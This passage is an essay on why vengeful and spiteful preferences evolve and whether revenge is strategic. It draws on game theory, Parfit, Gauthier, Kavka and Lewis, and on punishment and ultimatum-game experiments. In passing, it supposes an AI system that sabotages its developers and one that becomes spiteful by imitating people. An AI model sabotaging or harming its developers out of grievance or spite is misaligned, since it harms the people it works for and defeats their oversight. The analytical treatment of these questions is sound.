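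Vengeful preferences can survive in small groups because people in them meet again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight player 2 puts on the next encounter, given how likely it is and how long he has to wait. Suppose cheating ends the relationship. If he always cooperates, he gets 1 now and 1 in each later encounter, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating a calm partner gives him 2, so he cooperates only if δ is above 1/2. Cheating the mild avenger gives him 1.5, so he cooperates with her if δ is above 1/3. Partners whose δ lies between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore cooperate with her but would cheat a calm partner, and her gain from their cooperation can outweigh what she loses by taking revenge.

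Revenge also harms the avenger less in a small group. The victim can tell the others what happened, and they can stop dealing with the cheat, with little harm to anyone else. This lowers c, so less vengefulness is needed to deter cheating. Once selection in small groups has made people vengeful enough to deter strangers, their vengefulness can start to benefit them outside the group as well.

### Looking vengeful without paying for it

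Suppose a calm player looks exactly like an avenger. If only a tenth of the population is vengeful, player 2 cooperates with her 86% of the time, as often as he does with a real avenger. When he cheats her, she loses only 1 because she doesn't take revenge. She averages 0.684, compared with 0.418 for a real avenger and −0.036 for a calm player who looks calm, so selection should strongly favour such mimics.

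Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that mimics the Monarch. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed and taste foul, so birds learn to avoid their orange and black wings. Viceroys have nearly the same markings but don't eat milkweed. They do well while they are rare, but once they are common, hungry birds find it worthwhile to bite any butterfly with these markings and spit out the ones that taste bad. Both species can then survive if Monarchs can survive being spat out. The human equivalent would be a world with so many bluffers that people test every threat, so real avengers have to take revenge more often.

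In a small group, bluffing is hard because people soon find out who retaliates. But strangers know only which group someone belongs to, so each member would like the group to have a fearsome reputation while leaving the revenge to others. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups prevent this by setting a standard of vengefulness towards outsiders and giving less status to members who depart from it. Status brings better land, fishing holes and marriage partners, so a member who avoids taking revenge loses more than he saves. Groups can also demand signs of membership that are unpleasant to fake, such as tattoos, or punish outsiders who copy their dress.

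This explanation relies heavily on social norms. It also shifts part of the problem to enforcing the standard, which frequent contact within the group makes easier. In 2009, Friedman and Singh still considered mimicry an open problem for large populations without such groups.

### What others can observe

Mimicry matters because the argument depends on observability, meaning how well other agents can tell an agent's preferences before they deal with it. Selection removes avengers nobody can recognise, just as it removes angry responders when Ann can't see their tempers.

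Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove that when agents can't observe each other's preferences, any outcome that lasts must be an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Agents may have other preferences, but they behave as if they wanted only their material payoff. When preferences are fully visible, a lasting outcome must be efficient, which means it doesn't waste gains the agents could have shared.

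Visible preferences lead to efficiency through a mechanism called the "secret handshake". Suppose a population is stuck in a wasteful habit. Newcomers who can recognise each other follow the habit with everyone else but cooperate among themselves. They do as well as the others in ordinary encounters and better with each other, so they spread. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that pure selfishness has a similar weakness when agents can choose their partners, because selfish agents can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium.

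In practice, agents can partly observe each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues show that their conclusions for full and zero observability mostly survive small departures from either extreme. The exception is that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are unobservable become unstable if agents have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences clearly. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on how clear the signals are. If they are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing his action) remains stable, no matter how often agents receive them.

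### Spite in the game of Chicken

Visible preferences don't always prevent conflict. Two drivers head for each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or drive on. The first number in each cell is driver A's material payoff.

| | B yields | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A drives on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A selfish driver who expects the other to drive on will yield, because that gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Economists call the actions in such a game strategic substitutes, meaning that the more aggressive one side is, the less aggressive the other wants to be.

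Suppose A is spiteful and values her own payoff minus half of B's. If B drives on, yielding is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to her and crashing is worth 0, so she would rather crash. If B yields, she also prefers to drive on. A selfish B who can see this will yield, and A gets 3. She gains from wanting B to do badly, even if B has done her no wrong. Macé and colleagues would call this generalized spite, whereas the trust game rewarded only vengefulness.

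Two selfish drivers who can't coordinate each drive on half the time and average 1.5. A few spiteful drivers in a selfish population will therefore spread, because they get 3 against selfish drivers. But when two spiteful drivers meet, they crash and get nothing. With only these two types, selection stops when 60% of drivers are spiteful, and both types then average 1.2, less than the original population earned. A secret handshake could break up this mix, because drivers who recognised each other and both yielded would earn 2 each.

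Other games reward kindness. When two shops compete on price, a shopkeeper who visibly wishes her rival well charges more than pure self-interest would suggest. Her rival then raises his prices too, and both earn more. Their actions are strategic complements, meaning that a move by one side makes the other want to move in the same direction. Bester and Güth found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that whether altruism succeeds depends on which of the two kinds of game people play. Possajennikov used a related model in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* and found spite stable under a wide range of conditions.

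In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel looked for conditions that don't depend on one particular game, and followed how the distribution of preferences in a population changes over time. As Friedman and Singh describe their work, some departure from material self-interest almost always survives when others can observe it. Acting slightly differently from its best action barely lowers an agent's payoff, but can noticeably change the other side's response. Whether the departure is kind or spiteful depends on which response helps the agent.

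All of this again requires that others can see the preference. Possajennikov finds that when they can't, only selfish preferences are stable. In Chicken, if nobody can pick out the spiteful driver, nobody yields to her in particular, and she loses her advantage.

### The greenbeard objection

Biologists call a trait that signals its own presence a greenbeard, after a thought experiment in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins imagined a gene that gave its carriers a green beard and made them help anyone else who had one. The gene could spread because its carriers would help other carriers. But a mutant that had the beard and didn't help would do even better, since it would receive help without giving any. A greenbeard is therefore safe only if no mutant can have the sign without the behaviour. Some microbes meet this condition. In one social amoeba, for example, a single gene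 produces a protein that sticks cells together, and cells without the protein can't join the group.

Critics of Frank's theory say that his moral emotions are greenbeards. A blush or a furious face is the visible signal, and keeping a promise or taking revenge is the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Human emotions depend on many genes and on upbringing, so nothing obvious links the signal to the behaviour. Saying that the face is hard to fake only restates the problem, because selection should favour people who can fake it.

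Frank later accepted the green-beard label but still defended the theory. He suggested that an emotional signal may be too complicated for a cheat to evolve. The comparison with butterflies makes this sound more plausible than it is, because the Viceroy is a separate species and had to evolve the Monarch's markings. A human mimic can descend from real avengers, so he can inherit the furious face and need only lose the willingness to retaliate. Frank also suggested that honest types could keep changing their signal. But a new signal helps nobody until at least two individuals carry it, whereas a single cheat can exploit it as soon as it works.

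That last difficulty affects greenbeards that help each other, but not avengers. An avenger needs player 2 to fear her, but player 2 can be entirely selfish. Even a single avenger can benefit if she is fierce enough and others can see that she is. Mimics are still a problem, though, and the more serious of the two.

Supporters of the commitment theory answer that we should look at what people do before deciding what could have evolved. In ultimatum games like the one between Ann and Bob, people turn down unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. They do so less often when a computer made the offer, as Blount reported in 1995, or when the proposer's only alternative was even less fair, as Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in 2003. A commitment theory predicts this, because a threat is useful only against someone who could have acted differently. Genetic relatedness does not predict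 it, because relatives remain equally related whatever they offer each other. The refusals also don't have to serve a norm that benefits the group. A mafia boss who burns down a shop because its owner won't pay protection money is also refusing an offer, and his reputation for doing so makes him richer.

These findings support the claim that people have dispositions that would work as commitments. They don't show how those dispositions survived mimicry, and someone who simply resents ill will would behave the same way. To answer the greenbeard objection directly, we need evidence that people can tell committed people from others. Research on facial cues provides some. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) found that people could guess from photographs who had rejected an unfair offer more accurately than chance.

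Supporters say this is enough, since a commitment need only bring better offers some of the time. Friedman and Singh's example requires greater accuracy. The avenger with v = 2 gains by trusting player 2 only if he misreads her less than about 22% of the time, and he would be wrong 50% of the time by guessing. A milder avenger loses less when he misreads her, but she deters him only if he is nearly certain that she is vengeful. Judgements slightly better than chance would therefore not sustain vengeance in that game.

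A record of past behaviour is a better signal than a face. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran ultimatum games in which proposers could sometimes see which offers a responder had accepted or refused before. Responders demanded more when proposers could see this, so some were apparently building a tough reputation on purpose. Yet responders still refused some offers when nobody could see their record. Some people seem to be bluffing and others truly committed, roughly as in Friedman and Singh's mixed outcome. A record of refusing bad offers is also hard to fake, because a person has to refuse some and give up the money. The greenbeard objection therefore counts most against theories that rely on faces and least against those that rely on reputation. But someone who expects to deal with people for years may build a tough reputation by calculation alone, without any taste for revenge.

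A reputation for revenge can also hurt the person who has it. If Ann can choose who gets her offer, she will prefer people who rarely refuse, as Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr noted in 2009. A vengeful temper is therefore most useful when the other side can't deal with someone else.

### Why a preference and not a habit

The indirect approach assumes that agents act on preferences, but an agent could instead follow a fixed habit. A driver in Chicken who always drives on, whatever she wants or expects, gets the same payoff of 3 against a selfish opponent as the spiteful driver does, provided the opponent can see that she won't yield. So it is unclear why selection would produce a desire to harm the other driver when a habit would earn the same payoff.

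DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton note in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022) that earlier models ruled out agents who commit to an action regardless of what they believe about the other player. Their own model allows such agents, and preferences about other people's payoffs are then no longer the only strategy that can last. They then add a penalty for complexity, on the grounds that a more complicated strategy takes more brainpower to carry and use.

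If agents play only one game, the habit has the advantage here because it needs just one instruction, such as "drive on", and no reasoning about the opponent. If they play many different games, an agent that relies on habits needs a separate instruction for each, while an agent with a preference needs only one number, the weight it puts on the other player's payoff, and can work out what to do from that.

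Suppose each game needs its own habit, and each habit takes one instruction with a complexity penalty of 0.05, while a preference and the reasoning it requires have a penalty of 0.2. The habit has the smaller penalty when there is one game, but five games require five habits, whose combined penalty of 0.25 exceeds the preference's. The preference may fit each game less well than a habit made for it, so it beats the more flexible set of habits only if the penalty for separate instructions is large enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that in this case a preference about others' payoffs can be stable again.

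Their argument probably extends to vengefulness, though a vengeful agent also has to recognise wrongs, which adds complexity. A wish to get even with whoever betrayed you can cover an unpaid debt, a stolen goat, a broken alliance and kinds of betrayal that no ancestor ever met. But it applies just as readily when nobody knows about the avenger's temper or when the offender can't be deterred, and in those cases taking revenge only leaves her worse off.

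## Is revenge strategic? A motive and what it is for

If a taste for revenge spread because it frightened off cheats, revenge can look like a strategy in disguise. The avenger thinks she is settling a score, but on this view she is really keeping up her defences. Spelled out, the idea becomes an argument that resentful harm and strategic harm are the same thing:

1. Selection favoured the disposition to take revenge because it deters wrongs.
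2. So every act of revenge has a strategic explanation.
3. So there is no real difference between harming someone out of resentment and harming him as a means to an end.

The argument fails because in step 2 "strategic" describes the origin of a temper, while in step 3 it describes the motive for an act. Anyone who accepted the argument would have no reason to ask whether an AI system that sabotaged its developers had a grievance or was pursuing a goal. Some agents do blur the line between the two motives, but for other reasons.

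### Three questions about one fire

Suppose a man poisons a farmer's dog, and the farmer burns down the man's barn. We can ask why people have tempers like the farmer's. Perhaps people with such tempers were harmed less often. We can also ask why the farmer might want such a temper. He may have noticed that his other neighbours leave his animals alone, and be glad of it. Finally, we can ask why he burned the barn. He did it because the man killed his dog and he wanted the man to suffer.

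These answers don't depend on each other. The farmer burned the barn because of the dog, even if he has never heard of natural selection and wishes he could lose the temper that has put him in prison twice. Step 2 is about why such tempers exist, and we can't infer the farmer's own reason from it.

The same reasoning gives absurd results elsewhere. Selection favoured sexual desire because it leads to children, so by this reasoning a couple who have sex using contraception are really trying to have a baby, even though they are taking steps to avoid one.

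Even step 2 needs care, because only the threat of revenge brings a benefit, and the fire is pure loss. The evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen argues that every commitment follows this pattern in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (Cambridge University Press).

If step 3 were true, it would also make step 1 hard to believe. A farmer who harmed people only to prevent further wrongs would not set the fire if the neighbour was about to emigrate and nobody else would hear of it. A neighbour who knew this could tell when it was safe to poison the dog, just as player 2 knew he could safely cheat a calculating player 1.

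Step 1 may be false as well. The social theorist Jon Elster, who discussed feuding in *Norms of Revenge* (1990), argued that the benefits of any practice explain it only if there is some mechanism by which they keep it going. Feuds may make a village more polite, but that doesn't explain why people feud unless, say, polite villages grow faster or people notice the effect and keep feuding for that reason. Natural selection and the training of an AI system are both mechanisms of this kind, but they may not have operated in a particular case. Friedman and Singh's model has a long-run outcome without any vengeance, and Macé and colleagues point out that an AI system might become spiteful by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Such a system could be vengeful even if no version of it had ever gained by deterring anyone.

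### Becoming irrational on purpose

The farmer's temper came from his ancestors or his upbringing, but the line between resentment and strategy is harder to draw when an agent deliberately gives itself a temper. The standard example is what Parfit calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. If the man opens it, the robber may kill them all anyway, since they could describe his car to the police. If he refuses, the robber may kill one child to prove he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer get the robber what he wants, so he may as well run before the police arrive.

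Parfit holds that on any plausible theory it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is very irrational. He uses the robbery to reject a claim people sometimes make, that if it is rational to give yourself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. The man would be foolish to sober up while the robber was still in the house, but that doesn't make it sensible to ask someone to kill his children.

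Suppose there were a drug that made people vengeful for a week, and a merchant took it before a trip to a lawless town, making sure everybody knew. Someone cheats her anyway, and she spends her last money on having his cart burned. She took the drug for strategic reasons, but she has the cart burned because she wants him to suffer. Before taking the drug, she would have seen that revenge gains her nothing if she is leaving in the morning and never coming back, but now she doesn't care about that.

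Her case differs from the farmer's because the strategy was her own. That may affect how much we blame her, and it would matter for predicting whether she would take more of the drug next week, after it had worn off. But she still wasn't acting on a calculation when she burned the cart.

It might be hard to do this to oneself without a drug. Parfit discusses people who pay hypnotists to make them believe something they now think false but would benefit from believing. The hypnotists would also have to make them forget the visit, because they couldn't keep the belief if they remembered why they had it. Resentment usually includes a belief that the other person did wrong, and the anger of someone who remembered talking himself into that belief to improve his bargaining position might fade. An evolved temper doesn't have this weakness, since nobody remembers acquiring it.

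### Carrying out a threat because the policy was good

Gauthier, whose idea of constrained maximization came up in the debate over Frank's theory, denies that the drugged man acts irrationally. In his view, roughly, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent benefits from having. An agent who reasoned like this could carry out a threat without anger and without expecting to gain anything from it. Her reason would be that it was a good idea to adopt a policy that requires this act.

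Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains the reasoning with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both gain by harvesting together. But I am selling my farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so once you have helped me, I gain nothing by helping you. If I decide each act by its own consequences, I won't help, and since you can see this, you won't help me either. Gauthier argues that I should judge whole courses of action instead. The best one I can choose is to give you a sincere assurance and then keep it. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be even better for me, but I can't choose that course, because an assurance isn't sincere if I already plan to break it.

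Ten years earlier, in a paper on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had reasoned similarly about threats. He argued that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to act on it when deterrence failed.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers with a story about two people on a desert island, you and me, who cannot deceive each other. You keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave. I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so I do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for me to keep the coconut, even though I will die.

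Gauthier accepted this at first, but later added that the agent must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which my disposition to ignore threats once saved my life, so I have gained from it overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even the revised view implies that I should die for a coconut a few minutes before being rescued.

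Parfit also quotes Gauthier's defence of someone who disastrously carries out a threat after it has failed. Her reason, Gauthier wrote, was that the policy's expected value depended on her willingness to carry out the threat. Parfit answers, "So what?" He agrees that the policy depended on her willingness, but it has now failed, and carrying out the threat won't make it succeed. In his view, the policy required only the intention, and the act is an unwelcome side effect.

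Parfit seems right about threats, and by 1994 Gauthier largely agreed. Gauthier's theory of that year supports keeping assurances but not carrying out threats that have failed. The two differ because someone who helps with the second harvest still does better than if she had never made the agreement, whereas Player 1 in the trust game, who punishes a cheat and ends up with −1.6, does worse than if she had opted out.

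Still, an agent could follow a policy in this way even if doing so were irrational, and such an agent is the best case for the collapse argument. Her reason for acting now is the same as her reason for wanting the policy. But she doesn't resent the offender, so her case can't show that resentment is strategic, only that a commitment can work without it.

### Patriots who would take revenge

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers an agent that can't simply decide to follow a policy. His example is a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows this would be wrong.

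Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He also concludes that a rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, because a rational person can't intend to do something she sees conclusive reasons not to do. So he thinks it can be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education, until she cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. A vengeful agent, who wants to punish serious offenders however much this harms others, could form the intention without first corrupting herself. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out a related argument that anyone ready to retaliate in such cases must somehow fail to see that retaliating would be irrational.

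Kavka's argument rests on a distinction between wanting to have an intention and wanting to carry it out. The two normally go together, as when someone intends to paint her kitchen because she wants it painted. But a person may badly want to have a deterrent intention while hoping never to act on it. Kavka compares forming such an intention to Schelling's device of delegating a threat to an agent who is sure to carry it out. If no such person or machine is available, a defender can try to make his own future self into such an agent.

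The philosopher David Lewis applies the distinction to real people in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). If American missile crews have formed the intention to retaliate because that was the best way to protect their country, Lewis says, they did right, and they are also now vengeful. Their reason was patriotic, but they are now ready to massacre people after there is no country left to protect. Each of them is "benefactor and fiend in one". Lewis accepts both descriptions because one is about how they came to have the intention and the other is about what they would do. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to approve of a policy and condemn the acts it requires. Lewis similarly replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can judge them differently.

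Lewis notices a difficulty for his own side. An intention needs something to motivate it. If someone gives himself a desire that would make him retaliate, then retaliating satisfies one of his desires, so it seems rational after all. Lewis replies that it is rational in a minimal sense, since the new desire doesn't fit with everything else he wants. This reply doesn't apply to every avenger. The merchant's drug gave her a desire that clashes with her other plans. But Friedman and Singh's avenger has always wanted revenge along with other things, and she gives up exactly as much for it as it is worth to her, so her act isn't irrational even though it lowers her material payoff.

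Deliberate self-corruption is rare, and Lewis suggests a more realistic version in which people slack off in improving themselves. A man with a bad temper may know that he should work on it, but also that suppliers never try to overcharge him, so he puts it off. Most people whose tempers are useful to them are probably in roughly his position. They didn't choose the temper for its benefits, but the benefits are part of why they still have it. Kavka allows that in some situations it would even be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform.

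Lewis thinks that actual nuclear deterrence isn't paradoxical. After an attack, a commander wouldn't know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Because he could never know that only vengeance remained, Lewis thinks he wouldn't need to intend pure vengeance or convince the enemy that he did. Inference's *MAD Made World* quotes Lewis's remark that you don't tangle with tigers, along with Kavka's view that the ability to retaliate deters whatever a nation intends. If so, some agents are frightening enough that they gain little from also being vengeful. Seemingly pointless revenge may also be a gamble by someone who thinks it could still do some good.

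### Anger that comes when it pays

Some people scream at waiters and never at their boss, yet they may be sincerely furious with each waiter. Shouting at powerful people may have gone badly for them as children, or for their ancestors, and left them with a temper that rises only in front of the weak. So the fact that their anger follows their interests doesn't show that they are calculating what they can get away with.

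We could learn more about his motive by changing what he stands to gain. Suppose he learns that the waiter is quitting that night, so shouting can't improve the service. If he keeps shouting, he probably wasn't doing it for the service. If he stops at once, he may have been calculating, though his anger might also have been weak.

Anger can work as a commitment only if it doesn't depend too closely on whether retaliation would be beneficial. Otherwise it would fade after every one-off betrayal. But it can depend on facts settled before the wrong, such as the excuses Strawson lists, and still deter wrongdoing. So we should expect a useful temper to depend on who did the wrong and in what circumstances, but to change little with whether retaliation is still worthwhile.

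Feigned anger is easier to classify as strategic. Someone who calmly decides to shout and bang the table will stop once it no longer helps. Parfit observes that if people could deceive each other reliably, it would be best to appear disposed to carry out threats while remaining prudent. Only someone who can't keep up the pretence has a strategic reason to acquire the real disposition.

A pretence can become real, however, as Bob's empty threat to Ann did in Dufwenberg and colleagues' game. Kavka suggests that someone might bluff while trying to form a real intention to carry out the threat, and fall back on the bluff if he fails. Someone partway through that change might not know himself whether he would go through with it.

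### What each kind of agent would do

Resentful and strategic agents behave differently in some situations, which gives us a reason to resist the collapse argument. Experimenters can arrange these situations for people or for AI systems. The table compares four agents. The calculating punisher engages only in strategic punishment, and the policy-follower does whatever its policy requires. Of the other two, one has vengefulness and the other has generalized spite, a distinction drawn by Macé and colleagues. "Yes" means that the agent has a reason to harm the target, though it may not act on that reason if doing so would do the agent too much harm.

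| Would it harm the target … | Calculating punisher | Policy-follower | Vengeful agent | Generally spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in secret? | No, unless the harm itself prevents another wrong | Yes if others can read its policy; probably not if they see only its acts | Yes | Yes |
| at a last encounter? | Only if others will hear of it | Yes, if the policy covers it | Yes | Yes |
| after an apology and full compensation? | Only if wrongdoers often escape | Only if the policy says so | Only if it is still resentful | Yes |
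| when a cheaper deterrent exists? | No, it uses the cheaper one | Only if the policy already requires the harm | Yes | Yes |
| when the target did no wrong? | Only if others think he did | Only if he defied its threat | Only by mistake | Yes |

Whether a policy-follower punishes in secret depends on whether other people can read her policy or can only see what she does. Suppose player 1 has a policy of taking 1.2 from anyone who cheats her, losing 0.6 herself, and player 2 can read it. If the policy made an exception whenever nobody would find out who had hurt him, he would wait for such a chance, cheat her and keep his 2. Without the exception he would end up with 0.8, so he would cooperate. But if he can't read her policy and judges her only by what she has visibly done, she loses 0.6 by punishing him in secret and persuades nobody. A sensible policy would then leave secret cases out.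 Parfit makes a similar objection to Gauthier about promises. If someone could drop her trustworthy disposition just long enough to break a promise unnoticed, she would do better to drop it, even if she had needed it to make the promise.

A calculating punisher may also do harm in secret if the harm stops the offender directly, as disabling a burglar's van would. So secret harm is evidence of spite only if it leaves the target as able to do wrong as before.

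A calculating punisher may keep going after an apology when a vengeful one would stop. In the trust game, to leave player 1 as well off as if he had cooperated, a cheat has to hand over 2, which leaves him with 0. If he always had to do this, he would cooperate and get 1, so no further punishment would be needed. But if his victims caught him only a third of the time, he would average about 1.33 by cheating and compensating them when caught. A calculating punisher would then want to add a penalty, however sorry he was. This is why a supermarket may prosecute a shoplifter who offers to pay for the chocolate.

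A vengeful agent might let an offender off if he apologises or makes good the loss. On Strawson's account, resentment is a response to ill will, and a sincere apology shows that the ill will has gone. By Battigalli and colleagues' formula, someone who gets back everything she expected is no longer frustrated. But an avenger whom any apology would satisfy couldn't deter people who were good at apologising, so a vengeful temper would have to be somewhat hard to appease to work as a deterrent.

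The difference between the calculating punisher and the vengeful agent is clearer when a less harmful deterrent is available. If a new lock would keep the thief out just as well as breaking his legs, the calculating punisher buys the lock, while the vengeful agent may buy it and still want to break his legs. A policy-follower would have chosen the lock if it had been available when she set her policy. If it becomes available only after the theft, she may carry out the old threat and then change the policy.

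Harm to an innocent person isn't enough to identify general spite, because each of the other agents can also cause it. If everybody believes that an innocent man is the thief, punishing him deters other thieves just as much as punishing the real one would, so a purely calculating punisher has a reason to do it. The vengeful agent may simply have the wrong man. A policy-follower may have adopted a policy of extortion. The islander with the bomb could carry out his threat over a coconut he had no right to, killing someone who had only refused to hand it over. Evidence of general spite would have to be harm to someone whom neither the agent nor anyone else believes to have done wrong, and who hasn't defied any threat. The agent must also gain nothing from the harm, which rules out contests where a rival's setback moves it up the ranking.

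The vengeful agent and a policy-follower whose policy others can read are the hardest to tell apart, since both will retaliate in secret and at a last encounter. They differ in whether they want the harm to happen. Kavka says that a person with a deterrent intention may strongly wish not to carry it out. Suppose the farmer sets out to burn the barn only because he announced that he would, and on the way he learns that the law now forbids such fires and that everyone accepts this as a reason to release him from his threat. He would go home relieved, whereas a farmer who wanted the man to suffer would be disappointed and might look for another way to hurt him.

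## What people who retaliate are trying to achieve

A resentful person has a reason to punish in secret that a purely calculating one usually lacks, and experimenters can test for this motive. Motives are hard to distinguish in ordinary punishment because it both makes the wrongdoer worse off and shows him that somebody objects. Someone who only wants to hurt him will therefore do much the same thing as someone who only wants to teach him a lesson.

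### Punishment the wrongdoer never hears about

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the two motives by keeping wrongdoers from learning that they had been punished. They recruited 111 men in Zurich as punishers, and each played 54 one-shot trust games with different people. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6, and the trustee decided whether to return nothing, a quarter or half of one player's multiplied money to that player. A computer decided what the other player got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs, and every franc he spent on punishment took two from the trustee. Player 1 in the trust game faced the same rate, losing half a unit for each unit of harm.

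In some games the trustee would later get a letter telling him whether the punisher had taken money from him. In others he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had received or how much the computer had sent back. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this before they started.

They still punished trustees who had kept everything more than trustees who had sent back a fair share. The standardised effect on spending (Cohen's d) was 0.74 for secret punishment and 0.99 for open punishment. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

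A dislike of inequality, or a general wish to see others lose money, can't fully explain the secret punishment. When the computer had made all the decisions, leaving the trustee with just as much money but no blame, punishers spent significantly less. They also spent less in secret when the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of them. Only a few men punished trustees who had sent back half, and they spent as much on this in secret as openly, which is closer to what Macé and colleagues call generalized spite.

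Trustees learn nothing from being punished in secret, but a disposition to punish in secret can still deter people who know about it. The finding is therefore what we would expect if people punish from a motive that helps deter others, even though deterrence is not their goal. The punishers in this experiment gained nothing from the disposition, because trustees had no way of learning who had it.

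Punishers spent more when the trustee would find out about the punishment, and Crockett and colleagues take this as evidence that punishers also wanted to communicate a norm. But they acknowledge that punishers may have wanted to hurt the trustee's feelings as well as his finances. Many avengers would be disappointed if the offender blamed his losses on bad luck. The extra spending is therefore not a reliable measure of how much punishers wanted to deter.

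Strategy could also explain the secret punishment. The trustees didn't know who had punished them, but the experimenters could find out, and some of the punishers may have wanted to look like people who don't let others cheat them.

### Refusals that hurt only the person refusing

An earlier experiment tested whether people refuse unfair offers when refusing can't harm the proposer and, in one version, can't send him a message either. In an ordinary ultimatum game, if the responder refuses an offer, neither player gets anything. In an impunity game, the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. Someone offered 200 yen out of 1,000 can take it or get nothing, and the proposer keeps 800 either way. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with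 60–70% in the ordinary game. A similar share refused in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer never learned of the refusal.

Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences, which commits them to behaving consistently and preserves their reputation over time. But these refusals aren't revenge, because Friedman and Singh's avenger gets her satisfaction from harm, and refusing doesn't harm the other player. In Battigalli and colleagues' formula, an angry responder gives weight to the other player's payoff. Refusing doesn't change that payoff, so he should take the money. Perhaps the people who refused were too proud to accept a small share.

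Even if every proposer knew about such refusals in advance, they would deter only those who minded being turned down. Secret punishment is different because it costs the wrongdoer money. The refusals look more like a habit carried over from ordinary bargaining, where walking away from a bad deal hurts the other side, to a game where it doesn't. Of the findings here, this is the clearest sign of a disposition that generalizes poorly beyond the conditions that shaped it.

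The games may have been less private than they seemed, however. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, point out that Yamagishi's participants handed their decisions to an experimenter in an envelope, or entered them on a computer, and may have felt watched. They had 427 students in Hefei, China, go one at a time into a cubicle with an envelope that contained an offer and the cash. Most of the offers were 2 yuan out of 10. The student took the money or left it, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. (There were no real proposers, although the students believed there were.)

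In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) used real proposers, who sat in the same laboratory as the responders. The 156 participants, all students in Utrecht, played 48 rounds with changing partners. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split without knowing whether they were in an ultimatum game or an impunity game, so unfair offers were equally common in both, and responders had no reason to expect worse treatment in one than in the other. Proposers learned only their total at the end, so they couldn't learn anything from a refusal during the experiment.

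| Share who refused an unfair offer | Refusal costs the proposer his share | Proposer keeps his share but learns of the refusal | Proposer keeps his share and never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | 60–70% | 30–40% | Similar |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | Not tested | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, responder alone | Not tested | 52.6% | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | Not tested | 6.5% |

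In the Hefei experiment, the refusal rate stayed above half when either kind of audience was present. Removing both nearly halved it, to 31.3%. Concern for reputation could explain that drop. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to negative emotions, arguing that nobody could have known what these students did.

Their questionnaire casts some doubt on this. The students also marked which of nine imaginary splits of 10 yuan they would refuse. In the fully private condition, 35.9% said they would refuse 2 yuan, but 26.1% said they would refuse 9. Anger at unfair treatment can't explain refusing 9. Some students may have felt uneasy about taking more than their share, or about taking a stranger's money at all. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that anger motivated only some of the private refusals.

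In Utrecht, responders said afterwards that unfair offers had made them angrier in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, yet they refused far fewer of them. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse because of preferences about outcomes and not because of emotion. Their result counts against the idea that anger makes people refuse whatever the consequences, but not against theories in which anger changes what a person wants. Someone who wants to hurt the proposer has a reason to refuse only in the ultimatum game, because refusing in the impunity game doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. He may well be angrier when he can't retaliate, and Buskens and colleagues themselves suggest that the extra anger came from frustration at not being able to punish.

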